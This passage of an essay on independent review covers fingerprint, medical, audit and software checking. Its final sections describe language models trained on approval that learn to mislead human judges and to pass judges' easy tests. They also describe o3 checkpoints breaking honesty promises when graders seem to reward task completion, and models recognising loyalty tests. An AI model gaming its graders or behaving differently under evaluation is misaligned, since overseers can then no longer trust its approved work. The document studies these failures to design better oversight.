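More experienced readers did only slightly better. The number of discrepancies people found had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of papers they had published and 0.22 with the time they spent on the task. People who had published research and spent at least the typical amount of time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Experience can matter more in other work, as it did for the nurses described earlier, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers with differing amounts of experience shared faults.

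How people read the paper may have mattered more than who they were. Although the instructions told them to look for discrepancies, only 30% said they had done so in both of the main tables. Many had compared the two groups of patients or considered what the results meant, which is how researchers normally read. One person found 26 of the 39 discrepancies. A reviewer who recalculated every percentage and every change would have caught both of the examples above without knowing any cardiology.

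The most serious contradiction in this case was not visible in the paper at all. Cole and colleagues point out that another publication contained identical data. One paper described an observational study of 391 patients, and the other a randomised trial of 578. A cardiologist and a statistician could each read either paper with great care and never discover this, whereas a student with both papers on the desk could. (The journal treated the matter as partial duplicate publication.)

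Someone choosing a reviewer could list what the producer relied on and ask which items the reviewer would obtain separately. For a research paper, these might include the raw data, the original study plan and other papers by the same team. A reviewer who uses none of them can only judge whether the manuscript is consistent and plausible. A second reviewer from another department who also sees only the manuscript has the same limitation. If both reviewers ask the same language model for advice, they share one more influence on their judgment.

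### Two committees, one set of papers

Peer reviewers can disagree about which papers are good even when they have much in common. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

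Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them. The 2014 result therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3, and the 2021 result to about 0.4. Both are lower than the 0.52 for reviewers A and B in the last section, but they do not by themselves show that the committees had usefully independent judgment.

The lottery shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error that no committee notices, and two committees each accept a quarter of all papers at random. Their kappa is zero. If the conference publishes only the papers that both accept, it will publish about 63, and about six of these will contain a serious error, the same one in ten as among all 1,000 papers.

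Real committees are better than a lottery, but part of their disagreement has a similar origin. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. Two reviewers may disagree because one values a new theory and the other wants a practical result. Neither has made an error the other could catch, so this difference in taste lowers their agreement without making either reviewer better at checking whether the paper is correct.

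In terms of Broomell and Budescu's model, peer reviewers can have a high noise ratio and still share cues. The noise makes them disagree about which papers to accept, while the shared cues leave them open to the same mistakes, such as trusting a flawed result when the flaw is visible only in the raw data. Two committees can therefore have a low kappa for acceptance decisions even when they overlook nearly all of the same errors.

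To find out how much its second committee adds, a conference would have to look at errors instead of decisions. It could take the papers that both committees reviewed, find those in which someone later discovered a serious mistake, and count how often neither set of reports mentioned it.

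## Deciding what the reviewer sees before judging

A reviewer with different training and separate evidence can still repeat the producer's mistake after seeing the producer's answer. Anyone arranging a check therefore has to decide when to show the reviewer that answer. In blind review, the reviewer judges without seeing the producer's verdict. In informed review, the reviewer sees the verdict, or the reasoning behind it, before judging. The reviewer can also judge blind, write down a verdict, and then compare it with the producer's.

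Most everyday checking is informed review. A peer reviewer reads a paper's conclusions along with its methods, even when the authors' names are hidden. Blind review takes more work because someone has to prepare a version of the material without the answer, and the reviewer usually needs more time.

### What seeing the answer does

A reviewer who sees the producer's answer before judging can repeat its errors through anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and move too little away from it. An examiner who knows that a colleague has matched two fingerprints may read a smudge as the end of a ridge, because a ridge should end there if the prints match, and may honestly believe that the smudge supports the match. A reviewer can also repeat an error through deference, giving way despite having doubts, perhaps because the producer is more senior. A reviewer may also search less because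 somebody competent has already looked.

Hiding the producer's name and rank reduces deference, but the reviewer can still anchor on the producer's verdict. Hiding the verdict addresses both problems. Neither step guarantees a full search, because a blind reviewer may still rely on the other person, as the early-career nurses described earlier seem to have done when they went first in a pair.

A producer's answer can also help by pointing to evidence the reviewer would have overlooked. This works best when something is hard to find but easy to judge once found, such as a small spot on a scan. The producer can circle the spot to show the reviewer where to look, but a report that the scan is clear offers no such guidance and gives the reviewer a reason to stop searching.

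### Would a second fingerprint examiner catch the error?

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They decide that the two came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. US guidelines require a second examiner to verify identifications, but the second examiner typically knows the first one's verdict.

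Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, estimated what blind verification would catch. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 difficult pairs of prints from a pool of 744. An average of 23 examiners judged each pair, without seeing anyone else's answer.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, each on a different pair. Other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times in all, and none repeated the mistake. On five of the pairs, a large majority correctly excluded a match, and on the sixth most said they couldn't tell. This is good evidence that a blind second examiner would catch most such errors, but six pairs are too few to rule out an occasional print that many examiners would misidentify.

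False exclusions were far more common, at 5.3% of the matching pairs examiners saw. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude a matching pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues put the figure at 0.85%, because some pairs mislead more examiners than others, especially when a print is distorted. A blind second examiner would face the same difficulty but would still disagree with about 84% of the false exclusions.

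In a follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), 72 of the examiners judged some of their pairs again about seven months later, without knowing that they had seen them before. They repeated 30% of their own false exclusions, whereas a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. This group's false exclusion rate was 8.8%. A second look by the same examiner would reduce it to 2.7%, and a blind check by a different examiner would reduce it to 1.7%. Much of the advantage of using a different examiner comes from ability, because error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions and a colleague chosen at random is likely to make fewer.

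Disagreement doesn't always produce the right answer, so someone still has to work out what it means. When the 72 examiners looked again at 226 pairs they had wrongly excluded, they identified only 47 correctly. More often they switched to saying they couldn't tell.

Examiners in these studies never saw another examiner's verdict, so the studies can't measure what an organisation loses by showing it. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a study of firearms casework that compared second examiners who knew the first examiner's conclusion with those who didn't. The odds of disagreement were five times higher among those who didn't know. For example, if second examiners who knew the conclusion disagreed 2% of the time, those who didn't would disagree about 9% of the time. The gap was wider when the first examiner had higher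 status, which suggests that second examiners were deferring. But these were real cases in which nobody knew the true answer, so some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes.

Scurich and Albright call informed verification worse than ineffective because it gives the impression that two people independently reached the same conclusion. They are right that this agreement is worth little. But a study in which the correct answers are unknown cannot support their claim that there is no legitimate reason for informed verification.

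### The Mayfield case

In March 2004 the FBI identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. A second examiner verified the identification and a unit chief agreed with it, both already knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

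According to *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* (2006), a report by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the first examiner marked 15 features that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten were real features of Daoud's finger that happened to resemble Mayfield's. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. The crime-scene print gave little or no reason to see them, and the examiner had apparently read them into it after looking at Mayfield's. The suspect's print had biased him, so hiding a colleague's verdict would not have helped.

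The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the two examiners had biased his review. He also said he had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications.

Even so, the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. One important reason was that a court-appointed expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, also matched the print to Mayfield. This rules out deference to a colleague, but not anchoring on the FBI's conclusion. The expert later explained that finding eight matching features had moved him towards agreeing with the FBI, so although he was organisationally independent, he evidently knew its conclusion when he examined the print.

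A blind examiner might have made the same mistake, because the two prints would still have looked alike. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of more than 47 million people for the prints most like the one on the bag. Such a search is very good at finding the wrong person whose print an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match.

Knowing the answer doesn't always prevent an objection, either. The FBI prepared an enlargement for the Spanish police with all 15 features marked, and in April the Spanish laboratory reported a negative result. FBI laboratory staff responded that they were absolutely confident, but did not find out why the Spanish disagreed. The Inspector General thought they should have asked for the reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion.

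### Judging blind and then comparing

The FBI later adopted a version of judging blind and then comparing, which the Inspector General describes in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Examiners must finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. If they later rely on a feature they had not marked, they record it on a separate photograph, so others can see what they noticed only after looking at the suspect's print.

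The laboratory also requires blind verification when examiners reach a conclusion about only one print in a case. Blind verification covers exclusions and inconclusive results too, because a verifier who received only identifications would already know the first examiner's conclusion. A supervisor chooses a verifier from another team and supplies an unmarked photograph. The verifier doesn't see the database screen, which would reveal that a computer had suggested the match. The FBI had considered adding decoy prints but found that preparing them took too long. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the original conclusion.

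If the two examiners disagree, they exchange notes and discuss the evidence, and managers handle any disagreement they can't settle. The Inspector General had worried that one examiner might talk the other into agreeing, and recommended that new examiners do a full examination instead. The FBI kept the discussions but requires another blind verification of any identification that results from them. The case file must record every disagreement and how it ended, so that prosecutors can learn of it.

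Writing down the blind verdict preserves its value as evidence. If the reviewer changes their mind during the discussion, the organisation can look at what persuaded them and won't mistake the final agreement for two independent judgments.

Examiners also told the Inspector General that they had all been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had once been extremely unusual. This suggests the new procedure changed how examiners behave, though it doesn't show that their conclusions became more accurate. The FBI kept informed verification for its other identifications.

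### Double-checks on the ward

A hospital can require a second nurse to check a dose and still get very few independent checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. Some checks are "primed", meaning one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by announcing the dose.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses and counted independent and primed double-checks. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1%, received an independent check, and more than nine in ten received a primed one. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that received one did not have detectably fewer errors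 than those that received an incomplete check or none. Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether independence would have helped.

Other research on double-checking has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure how often it took place. They may therefore have found only that primed checks add little, not that independent checks add little.

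Many checks are also incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dose most often, but fewer than half of them did so. Separating two nurses won't help much if both skip the same items.

### Two readers for one scan

Radiologists often read each other's scans, but they disagree about whether it is worth the time. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies, excluding those only about screening. The two readers differed in a way that mattered in 0.4% to 22% of cases. A second reading generally found more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms.

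One of these studies compared separate and joint reading of 100 chest X-rays for lung cancer:

| | Cancers found | Normal X-rays cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 33% | 92% |
| Two reading separately | 46% | 87% |
| Two reading together | 37% | 92% |

Readers working together lost most of the gain in cancers found but avoided the extra false alarms. This is partly because they had to agree, whereas a suspicion from either reader was enough when they read separately.

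Geijer and Geijer also cite a review of CT scans in which major discrepancies occurred in 2.4% of cases overall, and less often when the second reader knew the first report. The lower rate could reflect anchoring, but it could also reflect fewer false alarms. In one of the 46 studies, a second radiologist who knew the first report still disagreed substantially with 17% of the reports on cancer patients' scans, although only 3% led to a change in treatment. In ordinary practice the second reader usually knows the first report, yet only two of the 46 studies came close to testing this.

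*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence for showing a reviewer what someone else found. In a UK lung-screening trial, radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, marked possible nodules (small growths, a few of which are cancers) on CT scans. One of four radiologists then accepted, rejected or corrected each mark and searched the scan for anything the radiographer had missed. The four radiologists also read other scans without marks.

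| Radiologist | Nodules found alone | Nodules found with marks | False positives per scan alone | False positives per scan with marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 78.9% | 90.4% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| B | 79.8% | 98.2% | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| C | 62.2% | 84.5% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| D | 89.2% | 90.1% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average | 77.5% | 90.8% | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The radiologist who had found the fewest nodules unaided improved the most, and the one who had found the most barely improved. Average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. There were about 1.9 real nodules per scan, so the marks led to roughly one extra false positive for each extra nodule found.

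The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the list of real nodules included some that a radiographer had marked and a radiologist had accepted. The study also compared one person with two, so it doesn't show that informed review is better than blind review. If a radiologist who finds 77.5% of nodules and a radiographer who finds 80% searched separately and merged their lists, they would together find 95.5% if their misses were independent, and fewer if the same nodules were hard for both. Separate searches might have worked as well as the marks, but they would have taken the radiologist longer.

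The design avoided much of the danger of seeing another reader's verdict before judging, because the radiographers' marks pointed to places on the scan and the radiologists had to search the scan again after reviewing them. A radiologist who reads a colleague's report that a scan is clear has no marked places to examine and no required second search.

### Reversing the order of the mammograms

Two readers who never see each other's verdicts could still lose attention on the same cases. In English breast screening, two people read the same batch of mammograms. If both read them in the same order and tire towards the end, they may miss the same cancers.

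Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a simple remedy in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016). In a randomised trial covering nearly 1.2 million women, the second reader went through some batches in the opposite order from the first. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women when the order was reversed and 0.87% when it was the same, a difference that could be due to chance.

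The trial found no detectable benefit from separating any lapses in this way in a very large programme, though it does not rule out that tired readers miss some cancers. Most cancers that both readers miss may be hard to see no matter when someone looks at them. Before imposing a difference on two reviewers, it is worth checking that it affects something that causes their errors.

### A scale of dependence from the nuclear industry

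Engineers who assess nuclear plants must estimate how often a second person will repeat the first person's error, usually without data on the two people. Many use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close together in time and place the two people work.

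Each level has a formula for the chance that the reviewer misses an error the producer has already made. In the formulas, *n* is what that chance would be if the reviewer and the producer were independent. The last two columns apply the formulas to the fingerprint examiners, with *n* at 5.3%. The first examiner wrongly excludes 53 out of 1,000 matching pairs.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance of repeating the error | False exclusions left, per 1,000 pairs |
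| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *n* | 5.3% | 2.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19*n*) / 20 | 10.0% | 5.3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*n*) / 7 | 18.8% | 10.0 |
| High | (1 + *n*) / 2 | 52.7% | 27.9 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 53 |

The estimate by Ulery and colleagues was 8.5 per 1,000, which falls between low and moderate dependence. An analyst who assumed zero dependence because the examiners worked entirely apart would have underestimated the remaining errors by a factor of three.

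The formulas are easier to understand as rates of copying. A reviewer who copies one verdict in 20 and otherwise judges independently has low dependence. Copying one in seven gives moderate dependence, and the half-copier described earlier has high dependence. People can show high dependence without copying. In the randomised trial of nurses described earlier, pairs who checked separately caught 77.7% of errors. Applied to the miss rate of nurses working alone, the formula for high dependence gives 77.5%.

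At high dependence, making the reviewer more accurate hardly reduces repeated errors. Halving the fingerprint reviewer's own error rate would lower the chance of a repeated error only from 52.7% to 51.3%, while reducing dependence from high to moderate would lower it to 18.8%. An organisation whose reviewers routinely see and accept the producer's answer should therefore consider hiding that answer before paying for more skilled reviewers.

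THERP's levels are coarse, and choosing between them takes judgment. The gap between moderate and high dependence is especially large. The scale also stops at independence, so it can't represent a reviewer who is strong exactly where the producer is weak. The scale is most useful for seeing how much a decision depends on an assumption about shared error. If a test with known errors is possible, its result should replace the assumed level.

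### Choosing by the cost of each error

Blind review usually catches more errors and raises more false alarms than informed review. It is worth choosing when:

extra errors caught × cost of a miss > extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm + cost of the extra work

In the chest X-ray example, separate reading is the blind arrangement and joint reading is the alternative. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a cancer, separate readers would find 46 of the cancers and joint readers 37, a difference of nine. Separate readers would also raise 117 false alarms instead of 72, an increase of 45. Ignoring the extra work, separate reading is better if missing a cancer is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

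If only ten of the 1,000 X-rays show a cancer, separate reading finds about one more cancer and raises about 50 more false alarms. To justify separate reading, a miss would now have to be about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. When errors are rarer, each missed error must do more harm to justify blind review.

Comparing verdicts afterwards can make a false alarm much less harmful, because a mistaken objection then leads to a discussion instead of a rejection. Suppose the readers of the first 1,000 X-rays discuss their disagreements and drop 30 of the 45 extra false alarms, but also dismiss two of the nine extra cancers. They still find seven more cancers than joint readers, with 15 more false alarms, so reading separately is better if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If the discussion dismisses real errors more often than this, a new reader can decide instead. In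 another study that Geijer and Geijer summarise, the most effective way to settle disagreements over chest X-rays was to ask a third radiologist who didn't know about the disagreement.

When a miss could kill someone or send them to prison, the reviewer should judge blind, and any objection should stop the work until someone has settled it on the evidence. When false alarms also do serious harm, the reviewer should still judge blind but compare verdicts before anyone rejects the work. Informed review is reasonable when misses do little harm or there is no time for two full examinations. The producer should then show the reviewer each finding and its location, withhold any verdict that the rest is clear, and leave the reviewer time to search the rest again.

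## Incentives, and producers who learn what the reviewer accepts

Hiding the producer's answer doesn't stop a reviewer from finding an error and deciding not to report it. An auditor who wants to keep a client may do this, and so may an engineer whose manager is impatient to ship. Even with a completely honest reviewer, the producer's errors tend to become the ones that reviewer lets through when approval decides which work gets used or which habits the producer keeps. Changing who pays the reviewer can remove the reason to withhold errors, but it doesn't stop the producer from adapting to what the reviewer accepts.

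### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the factory and the regulator. A firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

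- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning.

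Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000.

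The new arrangement removed most of the false reporting across all pollutants:

| | Plant hires the auditor | New arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

If the auditors never overstated pollution, the ones hired by plants passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit. An auditor's report that a reading was within the limit was then only 1.5 times as likely when this was true as when it was false, so it was worth no more than the half-copier's agreement. Under the new arrangement, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 14% and a likelihood ratio of about 7. (Both miss rates are minimums, because some readings will have been too high by chance.)

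Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore came from changing what firms stood to gain from reporting pollution, rather than from finding more skilled auditors.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit did not detectably rise. This fits how the regulator punishes plants. It ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because capping the most extreme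 1% of readings roughly halves it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, and without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and report whatever the plant wanted. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer.

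### What the standards require

Gujarat's auditors already worked for separate firms, so a different employer is not enough if the producer controls the reviewer's income. Standard 1012 from the engineering association IEEE (2005), which covers the checking of software, asks about three aspects of the reviewer's position:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any shared ones for faults that could hide errors.
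- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when. It can report to the developers and to the managers above them at the same time, without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developers can't end a review by cutting off its money.

The Gujarat auditors lacked financial independence. Managerial independence is relevant to the Miami footbridge, where the outside firm did not evaluate the joints, because a reviewer who chooses what to examine can at least decide to include them.

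An annex to the standard rates five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical: a separate organisation does the review | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the reviewer reports to the company running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
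| Internal: the developer uses its own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff check that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form where a software error could kill someone. (IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, which also covers hardware and whole systems.)

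*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from the National Academies Press, reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further a review team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them. An internal team already knows the system and costs less, but it faces pressure from colleagues and may unconsciously approve the group's mistakes.

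The European Union has a newer standard for the most capable AI models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led. Signing it is one voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Those that sign must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip this testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

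Both exemptions could matter. If evaluators missed a danger in the earlier model, a similar model may have the same danger and go without a new evaluation. Qualified outsiders will probably be hardest to find for a model that can do something new, which is when an outside view would be most useful.

### What a separate employer cannot fix

Organisational independence removes a reason to stay silent about an error, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the error, like the outside engineer who learned from the same textbook as the producer. The IEEE annex warns that internal reviewers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. The standard's technical independence brings in people who are new to the project, but they may still make the same mistakes as its developers.

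The Gujarat experiment has this limitation too. Auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures. If a procedure under-measures a pollutant, both will report the same low figure and the back-check will not reveal the error. Because the bonus depended on how closely an auditor matched the back-check, an auditor who used a better instrument and found the true level could have earned less than one who repeated the error.

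Despite this limitation, the experiment largely achieved its aim of stopping auditors from inventing data. An outside evaluator of an AI model has the same limitation if they run the same public benchmarks as the model's developer.

### Work that comes back until it passes

Suppose an honest reviewer accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. A producer who is right half the time submits 1,000 pieces. The reviewer accepts 450 correct pieces and 100 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted work is correct. The reviewer sends back the other 450.

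If the producer makes fresh attempts at each rejected task until the reviewer accepts one, the accepted work is still 82% correct, because every round has the same mix of correct and incorrect work. But all 1,000 tasks now end in approval, and 182 of the accepted results are wrong instead of 100.

With a producer who is right only one time in ten, the same procedure takes 3.7 attempts per task on average, and 667 of the 1,000 approved results are wrong. The reviewer's error rates are the same as before. Approval multiplies the odds that work is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whoever produced it, which here raises them only from 1:9 to 1:2.

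Resubmitting the same work unchanged is even worse. If the reviewer's verdict on a piece varies by chance, every piece will eventually pass, and the approved work will be no better than the producer's first drafts.

Putting everything the reviewer accepted through the same review again works well if the reviewer's mistakes are random lapses, but it catches few of the remaining errors if the mistakes are systematic, because the reviewer still can't see the errors missed the first time.

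| Share of accepted work that is correct | Producer right half the time | Producer right one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one review | 82% | 33% |
| After a second, if all mistakes are random | 95% | 69% |
| After a second, if three-quarters of the misses repeat | 86% | 40% |
| After a second, if all mistakes repeat | 82% | 33% |

In the third row, the second review catches a quarter of the remaining errors and rejects no correct work. If the other three-quarters would pass every time, further reviews would catch no more errors. A language model used as a reviewer may well keep passing the same errors, since the small models described earlier repeated most of theirs, and a model may also be lenient towards its own work.

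### Learning what passes

So far we have considered a producer that only tries again. A producer that learns from each verdict can change the kinds of errors it makes, and the reviewer's miss rate will then rise even though the reviewer has not changed.

Suppose the reviewer accepts 5% of obvious errors and 80% of plausible ones. If 80% of the errors are obvious and 20% are plausible, the reviewer accepts 20% of wrong work, as before. Now suppose the producer who is right one time in ten learns from approval, so that the next 1,000 pieces have the same mix as the work that passed.

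| Of 1,000 pieces | Before learning | After one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100 | 333 |
| Obvious errors | 720 | 133 |
| Plausible errors | 180 | 533 |
| Accepted by the reviewer | 270 | 733 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 20% | 65% |

The producer has improved, but by much less than the approval rate suggests. A manager who sees 73% of the work pass and still believes the reviewer misses 20% of errors will calculate that about 76% of the work is correct. The true figure is 33%. Approval now multiplies the odds that a piece of work is correct by 1.4, down from 4.5. The reviewer's difficulty function has not changed, but the producer's errors have shifted to where it is highest.

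### Training language models on approval

Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that get approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes errors harder for people to detect. They trained small models, now well out of date, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

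| | Rise in approval | Errors people missed before training | Errors people missed after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The judges had not become careless, since they spent slightly more time on the programs after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

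Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, even though they failed many of the problem's harder tests. These programs were also more tangled, so their faults were difficult to find by reading. Models rewarded for actual correctness instead misled people far less often.

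The results for the story questions are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they used a newer model and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance.

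Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long texts, and that withholding the story imitated people with no time to check a long source. But their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. Chandna and colleagues seem right that the study provides little evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. However, they did not repeat the tests with human judges, and would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the result for programs.

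The dispute between the two papers is more useful to someone arranging a check than either paper alone. When neither the producer nor the reviewer had the evidence, the producer could win approval only by being persuasive. When both had it, the producer won more approval by learning to be right. A reviewer who can check the work against its source is therefore less likely to train the producer to persuade instead of being right, and is also better at catching errors.

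### Learning to look for the grader

A model might learn to work out what its current grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning one reviewer's weak spots. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

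To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the models follow their developers, the copy trained on documents in which the leaders prefer honesty should keep the promise more often, and if they follow the grader, the other copy should.

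They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also influenced the model more as the run went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the results don't describe an ordinary user's experience, but they show that this kind of training can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about the grader.

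Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, may fail when the model learns what graders accept. They reason that a model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward will score well with all of them.

### Holding a reviewer back

One remedy is to keep a second reviewer whose verdicts never reach the producer. Suppose that in the example above this reviewer uses a different method and accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of errors, whether obvious or plausible. After the producer has learned what the original reviewer accepts, the second reviewer accepts 433 of the 1,000 pieces, and 69% of those are correct, compared with 41% of the pieces the original reviewer accepts.

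The gap between the two acceptance counts is also a warning sign, and one can measure it without knowing the right answers. Before the producer learns, each reviewer would accept 270 pieces. Afterwards, the original reviewer accepts 733 and the held-back reviewer accepts 433. A widening gap like this suggests that the producer is learning to satisfy its usual reviewer faster than it is learning to do the work.

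Keeping a reviewer out of training is not enough if it has the same weaknesses as the reviewer used in training. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the people who judged programs had given the model no feedback, but their checks were much the same as those used to set the reward, so they accepted the wrong programs too. It also makes sense to keep the held-out reviewer's criteria secret from a reward-seeking model. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a test of their loyalties and gave the answer they expected to be marked as right.

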